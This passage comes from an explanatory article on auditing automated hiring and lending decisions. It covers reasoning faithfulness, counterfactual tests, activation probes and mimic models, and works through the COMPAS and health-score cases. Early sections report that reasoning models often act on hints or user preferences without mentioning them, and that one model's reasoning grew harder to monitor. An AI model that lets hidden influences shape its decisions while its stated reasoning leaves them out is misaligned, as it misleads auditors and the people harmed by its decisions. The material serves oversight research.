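| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
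| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer as correct | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Somebody got this answer by unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% |

The sixth hint, which reordered the options, changed too few answers to be included. The two hints that models acknowledged least often are the most similar to what an everyday hiring file might contain, such as a note that the company rejected the applicant last year or that a senior manager admires them.

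The exact percentages are unreliable. DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgement rate was 74.8% in Young's experiment, nearly twice its rate in the earlier one, probably in part because Young's hints were more explicit and the standard for acknowledgement was looser. Grading the same responses a second way raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%. But the difference between reasoning and final answers seems too large to dismiss. A rough keyword count found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the answers, so an employer that keeps only the answers would lose most of the acknowledgements.

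Looking up documents makes omissions more likely. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 open-weight models questions along with evidence of the user's preferences, such as political views. The same evidence arrived either in the user's message or as the result of a tool call. The researchers measured $F$, the share of answers that followed the preference, and $V$, the share of those answers whose reasoning recorded a decision to do so. The share that followed the preference without recording it is then

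$$U = F(1 - V)$$

If half the answers follow the preference and this is stated in the reasoning for 60% of them, $U$ is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%. $U$ was 3 to 21 percentage points higher in all 15 models when the evidence came through a tool. The decision also appeared in the reasoning less often when the model had to infer the preference from raw emails or browsing history than when it read a summary.

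Telling the models to name every source and say how it shaped the answer didn't reliably help. It narrowed the gap in omissions between tools and messages in seven models and widened it in four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mostly because omissions became more common for messages. The models weren't making hiring decisions, but the manager's notes reach the screening model in the same way. If the notes mention a preference for graduates of one university, the model could act on it without recording it.

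*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) disputes hint tests as a measure of faithfulness, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint and that searching for certain words can mislead. *Thought Branches* (2025) uses a more informative method, restarting the model from different points in its reasoning to find where the hint begins to shift the answer. An auditor could do the same with stored reasoning. If the model rejects the applicant in half the runs that restart before the sentence about a career break, and in nearly all that restart after it, that sentence probably influenced the decision.

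Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ask whether an explanation helps somebody predict what the model will do in a similar case. They gave 18 models short profiles, for example of employees who might leave their jobs, and collected an answer and an explanation for each. Other language models then predicted the answer for a slightly different profile, first without the explanation and then with it. If $A_0$ and $A_1$ are the two accuracies, the explanation provides this share of the possible improvement:

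$$\frac{A_1 - A_0}{1 - A_0}$$

A rise from 70% to 78% would close 8 of the remaining 30 points, or about 27%. The actual figures ranged from 11% to 37%, and reasoning text led to the same conclusion as explanations written for users. Models' explanations of their own behavior were also better than those from other models, even stronger ones. However, 5 to 15% of the explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one dilemma about a car, GPT-5.2 chose to let four men die rather than swerve into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but it chose to swerve when the researchers swapped the sexes.

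Stored reasoning can therefore suggest what to test, but it doesn't prove why the model rejected somebody. It may also be getting less useful. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models, and that the model could do many more tasks without writing any reasoning. But Anthropic's own scores show less unfaithful reasoning in its more powerful models. Davies and Bearman found that no leading developer publishes a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests.

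### Changing the prompt

An auditor can also run counterfactual tests on the stored prompt, which don't depend on the model's own account.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated such tests for hiring, loans and university admissions. One language model read 30 applications and suggested concepts that might affect decisions. The software then wrote two versions of many applications, one with more of the concept and one with less, and sent both to the model under test. The software reported a concept if changing it shifted decisions significantly in one direction and the tested model's reasoning cited it in no more than 30% of the decisions that changed.

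In hiring, five of the seven models favoured women and five favoured people with Black-sounding names, mostly by 3 to 5 percentage points, and they usually didn't mention gender or race. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loan applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but cited religion in only 12.4% of the decisions that changed. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it treated the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the other, though each explanation would seem sensible on its own.

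The method finds only biases that a person or a model has suggested testing. When the researchers secretly instructed a model to be biased, the method detected 85% of the biases. Changing just one thing in an application is also hard, and the researchers discarded 42% of the suggested concepts because the edited applications differed in other ways too.

An auditor who changes only the name on a CV can miss a bias. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) created 4,100 anonymised CVs for Singapore and found that the languages a person speaks were enough to infer ethnicity, while hobbies and activities helped reveal gender. The auditor also has to change these proxy variables.

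The figures from hiring and lending are averages, and testing one rejection is harder. Suppose the model, at a temperature above zero, rejects this applicant in a share $p$ of its runs. If the auditor runs the original and the changed prompt $n$ times each, the difference between the two rejection rates has a standard error of roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With $p$ at 75% and 200 runs of each version, the standard error of the difference is 4.3 percentage points. The auditor would easily notice if removing the manager's notes cut the rejection rate to 40%, but would probably miss a 3-point effect of the applicant's name. Reducing the standard error to 1 point would take 3,750 runs of each version.

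The auditor also has to keep the rest of the prompt unchanged. Asking a model to explain itself may amplify its bias, according to Tan and colleagues, and *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites evidence that asking for explanations can make predictions less accurate. An auditor who adds "give your reasons" is therefore testing a slightly different system. An employer that wants explanations should request them from the start and test the system with that request included.

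### Storing activations

As a language model reads, each of its layers turns every token into a long list of numbers, called *activations*. If somebody stores them, an auditor can later look for a concept that nobody listed in advance. Suppose a rejected applicant claims age discrimination. The auditor finds out the ages of several hundred past applicants and trains a *probe*, a simple classifier that estimates the probability that an applicant is over 50:

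$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot a + b)}}$$

Here $a$ is the list of activations, and training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. If the probe works on applicants it wasn't trained on, the activations contain information about age.

The storage cost depends on how much the employer keeps. The figures in the table are based on a model with 80 layers and 8,192 two-byte numbers per token in each layer, 100,000 applications of 5,000 tokens each, and the price given earlier, 2 cents per gigabyte per month.

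| Activations stored | Per application | All applications | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every layer, every token | 6.6 GB | 655 TB | $13,100 |
| One layer, every token | 82 MB | 8.2 TB | $164 |
| One layer, last token | 16 kB | 1.6 GB | 3 cents |

The smallest record of a model's activations may miss a concept that the model represents in another layer or at an earlier token. But an employer with an open-weight model doesn't have to choose which activations to store, because it can keep the model and the full text and recalculate them almost exactly. If the model belongs to a supplier, the employer normally can't see the activations. Storing activations therefore makes most sense for suppliers that plan to delete a model.

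A successful probe shows that information is present in the model, but not that the model used it. For example, a model may encode an applicant's approximate age from the graduation year on a CV without using it in the decision. A model can also fail to use information it needs. *Interpretability without actionability* found that a model can give wrong answers even when its internal representations are nearly perfect.

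To test for use, an auditor with access to the model can remove the part of the activations that the probe reads,

$$a' = a - \frac{w \cdot a}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

and let the model finish from there. If it now rejects older applicants less often, it was probably using that information. But the same numbers may also encode years of experience, which the employer may legitimately consider. Changing the graduation year in the prompt is a useful second check. For race and gender at least, Arcuschin and colleagues cite earlier work by Karvonen and Marks showing that such internal representations do drive biased decisions.

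Some newer tools translate a model's activations into sentences. An auditor could use them to examine what information about an applicant the model's activations contain, without having to train a probe. The sentences can be fluent but wrong, so these tools need testing on cases where the answer is known. They also don't show whether the model used the information in its decision.

### Record formats for agents

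A screening system that chooses its own searches and next steps is a simple agent, and a list of its tool calls doesn't show why it made them. *Brain API* (Chernov, 2026) proposes a *decision artifact*, a stored record of how a system turned a goal into a plan. It contains the goal, the policy versions that applied, the circumstances at the time, the options considered, the chosen plan, and the reason for rejecting each alternative. In Chernov's example, a system has to summarise a dataset for a regulator. The record shows that the system rejected one program because it wasn't trusted enough and another because it would have processed the data in the wrong region.

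Chernov tested a prototype on access and security rules that other people had written. It could express 28 of the 49 policies in one library and gave the published verdict in all 42 test cases it could encode. A second set of rules exposed three defects, including an assumption that anything not forbidden was allowed, which would have inverted every authorisation policy. The artifacts contained the answers to all six of Chernov's audit questions, while an ordinary log contained the answers to two. Chernov could also re-derive every decision from its artifact alone.

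These results cover only fixed rules. Chernov did not measure how well the system generates options, ranks them or plans its steps, where a language model's judgement would matter most. For the employer, such a record could reliably explain a rejection for lack of a work permit. But if the model judged the applicant's experience to be weaker than other applicants', the reason field would probably contain the model's own explanation, which may leave out what influenced its judgement.

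*TRACE*, another format from 2026, records an agent's reasoning as an argument. Brandes describes fields for the claim, the evidence, the principles that connect them, possible objections and a verdict. As with Brandes's own format, automatic checks can't tell whether the entries are true. *TRACE* also doesn't record who had authority to decide or how to challenge the result. The employer would have to add the recruiter's name and a route for complaints.

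## How is a proxy model built from recorded decisions?

Decision records can also show how a system treats people in general. Suppose that before the lender built its additive model, it used a scoring system from a supplier. An auditor has 20,000 of the old decision records, but the supplier won't reveal the system or let anyone run it. The auditor can't change an input to see what happens, but can train a *proxy model* on the records and study that instead. There are three kinds of proxy model, each suited to a different question.

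| Proxy model | What it predicts | What the auditor can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Mimic model | The system's own score | How much each feature seems to affect the score |
| Outcome model | What happened afterwards, such as default | How much each feature should count, judging by real outcomes |
| Attribute model | Something nobody recorded, such as ethnicity | Whether the system treats groups differently |

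### From decision trees to local approximations

Mimic models are about thirty years old. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) describes TREPAN, an algorithm that builds a decision tree to imitate a neural network. An ordinary tree algorithm runs short of data because each question divides the training cases into smaller groups. TREPAN generates more cases that fit the branch it is working on and uses the network to classify them, so it has at least 1,000 cases for every question.

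TREPAN also chooses which branch $n$ to extend next by calculating

$$f(n) = \text{reach}(n) \times (1 - \text{fidelity}(n))$$

where reach is the share of cases that arrive at the branch and fidelity is the share of those on which the tree and the network agree. If 30% of cases reach one branch with 90% agreement, it scores 0.03. A branch that only 10% reach, but with 60% agreement, scores 0.04, so TREPAN works on that one first.

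Craven and Shavlik limited the trees to 15 branching points and tested them on four datasets. The trees agreed with the networks they imitated on 86 to 96% of test cases. On heart disease data, TREPAN's trees classified 81.8% of patients correctly, compared with 84.5% for the networks and 71.0% for ordinary trees trained directly on the patient data.

*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) groups TREPAN with *distillation*, in which engineers train a simple "student" model on the outputs of a complex "teacher". LIME, a widely used method from 2016, imitates the system only near one case. It makes altered copies of an application, gets the system's score for each, and fits a short linear formula to those scores, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. LIME and TREPAN both require running the system on new cases, which the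 lender's auditor can't do.

### Distill-and-Compare

*Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2018) presents a method for auditors who have only records. The records must contain the system's scores, the later outcomes and at least some of the features. The auditor trains two additive models on the same cases, one to predict the scores and one to predict the outcomes, and looks for differences between them.

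The first step is to put scores and outcomes on the same scale. Suppose the supplier's scores run from 0 to 1,000, and 20% of borrowers with about 600 points defaulted, compared with 30% at 700 points and 50% at 800. In log-odds, these shares are −1.39, −0.85 and 0, so the step from 600 to 700 points adds 0.54, while the step from 700 to 800 adds 0.85. The auditor fits a non-decreasing curve through such values and uses it to convert every score. Tan and colleagues needed this *calibration* for two of the four scores they audited. One of these, a Chicago police score, barely tracked the real risk below 350 points and then rose steeply with it.

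However, if the supplier's system overstated everybody's risk by the same amount, calibration would hide the error. The comparison can therefore show how the system distributes risk among borrowers, but not whether it is too strict overall.

The auditor then trains the mimic model to minimise the average squared error over all $N$ records:

$$L = \frac{(S_1 - M_1)^2 + (S_2 - M_2)^2 + \dots + (S_N - M_N)^2}{N}$$

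Here $S_1$ is the calibrated score in the first record, $M_1$ is the mimic's prediction for it, and so on. The outcome model has the same form and uses the same features, but it is trained on whether each borrower defaulted. Both models must be of the same kind so that we can compare them. This is easy with additive models, because we can subtract one model's late-payments curve from the other's, but there is no sensible way to subtract one random forest from another.

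Suppose two late payments add 0.4 to the log-odds of default in the mimic model and 0.1 in the outcome model. The supplier's system then seems to add 0.3 more than the borrowers' repayments justify, which multiplies the odds by an extra factor of 1.35.

That gap could be an accident of which borrowers are in the data. To find out, the auditor trains both models many times on different random parts of the records and measures how much their contributions vary. If $s$ is the mimic's contribution and $o$ the outcome model's, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is

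$$(s - o) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\text{Var}(s) + \text{Var}(o) - 2\,\text{Cov}(s, o)}$$

With variances of 0.004 and 0.006 and a covariance of 0.002, this gives

$$0.30 \pm 1.96\sqrt{0.004 + 0.006 - 0.004} = 0.30 \pm 0.15$$

The interval runs from 0.15 to 0.45, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. The covariance matters because both models learn from the same borrowers, so an unusual group will often shift both curves in the same direction. Without the covariance term, the margin would be 0.20.

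Tan and colleagues estimate the variances in two stages. They set aside a random test set $K$ times, and each time divide the remaining records into training and validation data in $L$ different ways. If $\bar{h}_k$ is a feature's average contribution in the $L$ models from round $k$, and $\bar{h}$ is its average over all the models, the estimate is

$$\text{Var}(h) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(\bar{h}_k - \bar{h}\right)^2$$

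This tends to overstate the real variation, which makes false alarms less likely. But each interval covers only one point on a curve, such as two late payments, so an auditor who checks dozens of points should still expect an occasional difference by chance.

The lender has no outcomes for applicants it refused, so the auditor has to train both models on approved loans, and the results may not hold for the refused applicants.

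### What the 2018 audits found

Tan and colleagues first tried the method on two scores whose workings were at least partly known. One was a published formula for the chance that a person stopped by the New York police had a weapon. It gives three points if the officer saw a suspicious object, one for the sight or sound of criminal activity, and one for a bulge in the person's clothing. They calculated this score for 126,457 stops and gave the mimic model 40 features. The model recovered the weights 3, 1 and 1 and gave all the other features a weight of zero. This was an easy test, because the formula was itself additive and all its features were in the data.

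The other was a Chicago police score for the risk of being involved in a shooting, as either victim or offender. The published data had 16 features, and the police said they used only eight. The mimic gave weight to those eight and almost none to the others, which included race and sex. The outcome model did use the other eight, so they contained information about shootings that the police score left out.

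The researchers then audited two scores whose workings they didn't know. One was COMPAS, the reoffending score. The other was the rating that Lending Club, an online lender, gave its loans. The table shows the mimic models' typical error (root mean squared error) for all four scores.

| Score | Scale | Linear mimic | Additive mimic with pairs | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop-and-frisk | 0–5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
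| Chicago police | 0–500 | 17.4 | 16.5 | 14.0 |
| Lending Club | 2–36 | 3.27 | 2.52 | 2.48 |
| COMPAS | 1–10 | 2.11 | 2.00 | 2.02 |

An error of 2 on a ten-point scale is large, so the COMPAS mimic could easily predict a 6 where COMPAS gave a 4. The mimic and outcome models agreed on the effect of earlier offences but disagreed on race and sex. The mimic gave Black defendants a higher risk and white defendants a lower one than the recorded outcomes supported, and it overstated the risk for women. The models also differed for the youngest and oldest defendants, though the result for age was later disputed.

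Tan and colleagues presented these differences as leads to investigate. COMPAS might be too simple to capture some combinations of features, or it might have been trained on data about different people. Only 19% of the people in the data were women. The outcomes may also reflect discrimination, since the police may arrest some groups more readily than others.

The Lending Club audit covered loans from 2007 to 2011. In the outcome model, a home mortgage raised the risk of default more in 2007 and 2008, around the time of the subprime housing crisis, than in later years. The effect was much smaller in the mimic. Tan and colleagues suggest that the company may have updated its ratings slowly as conditions changed. Nobody had to suspect this difference between the models in advance, whereas a counterfactual test requires choosing a particular feature to change.

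### Testing for missing features

A mimic may fit badly because the system used information that the auditor doesn't have. Suppose the supplier's system also considered applicants' savings, which the lender never stored. For an applicant with no savings, the mimic would predict too low a score. The outcome model would also underestimate this person's risk, because savings help people repay. The two models would tend to make errors on the same people.

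Tan and colleagues turned this into a test by calculating the correlation between the mimic model's errors and the outcome model's errors. For COMPAS, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation was 0.10 to 0.13. For the other three scores, all the intervals lay between −0.03 and 0.03 on each of the three measures of correlation they used.

The COMPAS correlation is weak but clearly above zero, and other evidence also pointed to missing features. A random forest, which can learn much more complicated patterns, fitted no better than the additive model. The amount of training data also made little difference. Adding 3,000 people who had scores but no recorded outcomes reduced the error from 2.00 to 1.98, and training on only 1,000 people raised it to 2.1. The evidence of missing features also weakens the findings on race and sex, because a missing feature that differs between groups could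 produce the same gaps.

The test can detect a missing feature only if that feature predicts the outcome. If the supplier's system had penalised applicants for something irrelevant, such as the spelling of their street name, leaving that feature out would cause errors in the mimic but not in the outcome model, and the correlation would stay near zero. A result near zero therefore doesn't rule out the arbitrary features that an applicant would most want to know about.

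### Newer mimic models

Auditors who can run the system have more options, and a language model can now do much of the auditing. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (Liu and Yang, 2026), GPT-6 Astra audited 32 models that predict how patients fare after a stroke. Astra could only send each model data on invented patients and see the predictions. It then wrote a formula to imitate the model. A typical audit took 16 minutes.

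On average, Astra's formulas explained 97.6% of the variation in the models' log-odds, compared with 95.9% for additive mimics fitted by an analyst. But a typical Astra formula had 128 terms, while the analyst's had 42, and Liu and Yang acknowledge that no clinician could understand one of Astra's at a glance.

They had also planted a flaw, such as a reversed effect of age, in 24 of the models. Astra found the flaw in 69 of 72 audits and listed it first in 68 of them. A script written to look for the same three kinds of flaw found all 24. Astra's instructions also named the three kinds, so the experiment doesn't show how well it would detect a kind it wasn't told about.

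Astra also reported many problems that didn't matter or didn't exist. Of the 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60% failed the check. Most of those described effects that were real but small. In 15% of all the checkable reports, the researchers couldn't find the problem in the model. Since checking a report takes only a few more queries, an auditor can have a program do it before anybody reads the list.

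A mimic can need hundreds of queries before its results are usable. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) trained one to imitate HateBERT, a language model for detecting abusive text. The mimic's estimate of the accuracy gap between groups matched HateBERT's actual gap only after about 500 to 750 queries.

Researchers also fit mimics to language models' decisions. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) models a choice between options A and B as

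$$\Pr(A) = \sigma\Big(\alpha + \sum_j \beta_j \Delta_j\Big)$$

where $\Delta_j$ is the difference between the options on attribute $j$, $\beta_j$ is the weight that the language model seems to give that attribute, and $\sigma$ converts log-odds into a probability. Suppose the employer's screening model compares two applicants. A is two steps ahead on experience, which has a weight of 0.3, and one step ahead on qualifications, which has a weight of 0.9. The contributions are 0.6 and 0.9, so if $\alpha$ is zero, the model should choose A about 82% of the time, mainly because of qualifications. If its written explanation cites experience, the employer has a reason to doubt it.

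*Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions* (2026) similarly fits one statistical formula to a language model's answers about many simulated patients. The method revealed biases and inaccuracies.

Some newer methods try to avoid the gap between a mimic and the system. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) calculates each feature's importance without training a mimic. *Interpretable AI with Local Distillation* (2026) instead fits a linear formula for each new case, with guidance from a more accurate model, and uses only that formula to make the prediction. A lender could then give an applicant the actual formula behind the decision. But each applicant would get a different formula, so it would be harder to check that the lender treats similar people alike.

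### When the system predicts the wrong outcome

An outcome model is useful only if the auditor chooses the right outcome. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial score that American health systems use to select patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. They had the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital, including the scores, the inputs, and later medical costs and illnesses. The hospital automatically selected patients in the top 3% of scores for extra care and referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors.

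At the cutoff for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, 26.3% more than the white patients' average of 3.8. The researchers then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the cutoff were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

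The system didn't use race. Its developers had trained it to predict next year's medical costs, and it did so about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of illnesses, probably because they faced more obstacles to getting care. An accurate cost forecast therefore made them look healthier than they were. An auditor who compared the score only with later costs would have found almost nothing wrong.

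Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models of their own, each to predict a different outcome, and didn't use race as an input either. The table describes the patients in the top 3% of each model's predicted risk.

| Outcome the model predicts | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
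| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three outcomes are defensible ways to measure who needs help, yet the choice among them nearly doubles the share of Black patients. Having doctors in the process changed little. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, whereas choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each level of the score would have raised that share to 26.9%.

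The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers to predict a combination of health and cost instead, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

The lender's auditor should also compare the scores with more than one outcome. If the supplier trained its system to predict which accounts the lender would send to debt collectors, the scores would partly reflect whom staff chose to pursue. Comparing the scores with missed payments could reveal this.

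### Predicting an attribute that nobody recorded

Obermeyer and colleagues could compare racial groups because patients had told the hospital their race. American lenders generally aren't allowed to ask applicants their race, except on mortgage applications. Regulators and researchers therefore often estimate it with *Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding* (BISG), which combines an applicant's surname and address with census data. *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* (2026) recounts how the CFPB used such estimates in 2013 to detect racial disparities in car loans.

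The probability that an applicant belongs to group $r$ is

$$p_r = \frac{q_r\, d_r}{\sum_k q_k\, d_k}$$

where $q_r$ is the share of people with the applicant's surname who belong to that group, and $d_r$ is the share of the group that lives in the applicant's area. The sum covers every group.

Suppose 30% of people with a certain surname belong to group A. As in the earlier example, 60% of group A and 20% of everybody else live in the northern district. For an applicant there with that surname, the probability of belonging to group A is

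$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.6}{0.3 \times 0.6 + 0.7 \times 0.2} \approx 0.56$$

For somebody with the same surname who lives elsewhere, it is only 0.18.

The formula assumes that within each group, a person's surname is unrelated to where they live. That isn't quite true, because relatives often share a surname and live near one another. The method also needs a census table of surnames by group, and many names are missing from it. *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction* (2026) fills those gaps with a model trained on the names in the table.

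Estimates of a disparity can be wrong even when the probabilities behind them are accurate. Suppose the lender approves 50% of group A and 80% of everyone else, a gap of 30 points. Of 2,000 applicants, half have names and addresses that give an 80% probability of belonging to group A, and the other half have a 20% probability. If these probabilities are right, the first half contains 800 members of group A and 200 others, so the lender approves 400 + 160 = 560 of them. In the second half, it approves 100 + 640 = 740. The auditor can see these totals but not who belongs to which group, and could estimate the gap in three ways.

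| Method | Group A approved | Others approved | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assign everybody to the more likely group | 56% | 74% | 18 |
| Count each person partly in both groups, by probability | 59.6% | 70.4% | 10.8 |
| Regression on the probabilities | 50% | 80% | 30 |
| True rates | 50% | 80% | 30 |

The first two methods mix the groups together and so shrink the gap. The regression looks for the two approval rates, $a$ and $b$, that explain both totals:

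$$0.8a + 0.2b = 0.56, \qquad 0.2a + 0.8b = 0.74$$

*Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026) cites research finding that assigning people to categories causes more error than using probabilities. In the example, however, weighting by probability gives the worst of the three estimates, so the error also depends on how the auditor uses the probabilities.

The shrinkage can be just as large in real data. In *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2023) tested several methods on voters in North Carolina, who state their race when they register. The true gap between the shares of Black and white voters registered as Democrats was 54.6 percentage points. The most popular method estimated 24.1, while their method, BIRDiE, estimated 48.5 from the same probabilities. BIRDiE assumes that surnames don't affect the outcome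 among people of the same race who live in the same place.

The simple regression needs the stronger assumption that neither name nor address affects the decision within a group. The lender's use of the district would violate this assumption. Suppose the first 1,000 applicants all live in the north, where approval rates are 45% for group A and 75% for others. In the rest of the country, the rates are 55% and 85%. The true gap is now 36 points, but the regression estimates 47 because it attributes part of the district's effect to ethnicity.

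*Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer, 2025) proposes using only the surname, without the address, which avoids this problem but makes the estimate less precise. It also adjusts the starting probabilities to account for applicants' incomes. On partly synthetic mortgage data from Los Angeles, the typical error in the ratio of Black to white approval rates was 2.2 points with this approach, compared with 10.6 with standard weighting.

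Assigning people to categories can exaggerate a gap for the same reason. In *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) predicted the race of 1.85 million North Carolina voters from their names and addresses. The method labelled 32% of Black voters as white, and 22% of the people it labelled Black were white. The researchers then matched the voters with average car insurance prices for their postal area, age and sex. Based on self-reported race, Black voters faced prices about $2.66 a month higher than white voters. Mixing up the groups should have reduced the estimate to $1.71, but using the predicted labels raised it to $3.42.

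The errors were related to the prices. Black voters in mostly white areas were presumably more likely to be mislabeled, and those areas may also have had cheaper insurance. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2018) had already identified how such errors can inflate an estimate, and found that the result is sensitive to the probability an auditor requires before assigning someone to a group.

*Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019) shows that names and addresses generally can't determine a disparity without further assumptions. In the example with the district effect, the auditor sees 510 approvals in the north and 790 elsewhere. If the lender approved all 200 people in the north who aren't in group A, and nobody in group A elsewhere, it approved 31% of group A and 99% of everyone else. At the opposite extreme, it approved 71% of group A and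 59% of everyone else. The totals and probabilities alone are therefore consistent with any gap from 68 points against group A to 12 points in its favour.

Where the law allows it, an auditor can narrow that range by asking a random sample of applicants for their ethnicity and comparing their answers with the predictions. The sample should be large enough to show whether the errors differ between districts and between approved and refused applicants.

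## When does a proxy model mislead an auditor?

A mimic model that agrees with the supplier's system on 90% of the 20,000 records sounds reliable. It still gets 2,000 decisions wrong, and those may well be the ones that people dispute. Suppose the system refused 4,000 applicants:

| The system's decision | Records | Mimic disagrees | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 4,000 | 1,400 | 35% |
| Approve | 16,000 | 600 | 4% |
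| All | 20,000 | 2,000 | 10% |

Nearly all complaints come from people who were refused, and the mimic's fidelity on refusals is only 65%. Overall fidelity can hide this, because a mimic that approved everybody would still reach 80%. The auditor should therefore report fidelity separately for refusals, for each group and for scores near the threshold. Before using the mimic's curves to explain one refusal, the auditor should also check that the mimic refuses that applicant, because otherwise its curves can't explain the decision.

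Cases where the proxy and the system disagree are also worth reading, because the system may be at fault. In *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) found people with long or violent criminal histories who had the lowest possible COMPAS score. The researchers suspect data-entry errors. COMPAS uses 137 answers per person, so if 1% of answers were wrong, about three forms in four would contain at least one mistake.

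Rudin thinks people shouldn't rely on proxy models for high-stakes decisions at all, because the proxies don't match the original system perfectly. A proxy that did would make the original unnecessary. When the match is imperfect, people don't know which of the proxy's explanations to believe, so they can't trust the system either. She would call a proxy's output a summary of the system's predictions rather than an explanation, because even a proxy that reproduces those predictions almost perfectly may use different features. She recommends using a readable model instead, since people can see exactly how it makes its predictions and it is often nearly as accurate.

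This is good advice for a lender choosing its next system. But an auditor usually has to examine a system that somebody else chose and that has already refused the people the auditor is acting for. Suppliers that charge for each prediction also have a strong reason to keep their models secret, and Rudin sees policy as the only remedy.

### Does a flat curve for race clear the system?

Two mimics can be equally faithful and still give weight to different features. In an extreme case, everybody in the northern district belongs to ethnic group A and nobody elsewhere does. The system adds 0.4 to the log-odds of default for northern applicants. One mimic could assign the whole 0.4 to the district, another to ethnicity, and a third 0.2 to each. All three predict the same score for every applicant, so they are equally faithful by any measure. The first has a flat curve for ethnicity, yet the system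 adds 0.4 to group A's scores because of where its members live.

Real features rarely overlap completely, but partial overlap is enough to mislead an auditor. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) trained several kinds of additive model on the COMPAS data from Broward County. Of three models with similar accuracy, one showed no effect of race and another showed a strong one. These models predicted reoffending rather than the COMPAS score, but mimics have the same problem.

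The training method can produce this difference. An explainable boosting machine takes features in turn and tends to share an effect among those that overlap. Chang and colleagues also built a version that picks the most useful feature at each step. That version's curve for race was almost flat, probably because stronger features already carried most of the same information. Its error was 0.5% higher than the ordinary version's overall and 6% higher for Asian defendants, though there were only 31 of them. The researchers recommend the ordinary version to anyone looking for bias.

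A flat curve for race shows only that race adds little to this mimic's predictions once it has the other features. That is some evidence that the system doesn't use race directly. In the Chicago police audit, the flat curve agreed with the police's own account of their score, and Tan and colleagues reasonably counted this as a success for their method. But a flat curve doesn't show that the score treats racial groups alike, because the features it uses may differ between them. An auditor who knows people's race can check that without a mimic, by comparing the groups' average scores.

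For the narrower question of how much a system relies on race, the best remedy is to examine many good mimics instead of one. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) measures a model's reliance on a feature by swapping that feature's values between people and seeing how much the error grows:

$$\text{reliance} = \frac{\text{error after swapping}}{\text{original error}}$$

A reliance of 1 means the model doesn't rely on the feature. The method then finds the lowest and highest reliance among all models of a given type whose error is close to the best. For COMPAS, the range for race and sex together was 1.00 to 1.56, so at least one of these models ignores both, while the error of another grows by 56% without them. *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) found similar variation among good models that predict reoffending for 7,214 Broward County defendants. Some didn't rely on race, and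 race tended to matter only in models that didn't rely on criminal history.

A wide range is frustrating, but it represents the uncertainty better than a single curve. It still covers only the types of model searched, so the system's real reliance could lie outside it.

### The dispute over age in COMPAS

A proxy model can also mislead an auditor if it has the wrong functional form. For example, a system might add 1.0 to the log-odds of 20-year-olds, add nothing for people aged 40 or 60, and ignore ethnicity.

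| Age | System adds | Share of group A | Share of others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.0 | 40% | 20% |
| 40 | 0 | 20% | 60% |
| 60 | 0 | 40% | 20% |

The average age is 40 in both groups, so a mimic that is linear in age predicts the same average score for both. The actual averages are 0.4 for group A and 0.2 for the other group. If ethnicity is among its features, the mimic will attribute the 0.2 difference to ethnicity. A mimic that fits a curve for age would give ethnicity no weight.

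Rudin and colleagues argue that something like this happened to ProPublica, an American news organisation. ProPublica had used a regression to conclude that Black defendants received higher COMPAS scores even after adjusting for age, sex and criminal history. They say the regression modelled the effect of age as a straight line, when the real effect is curved.

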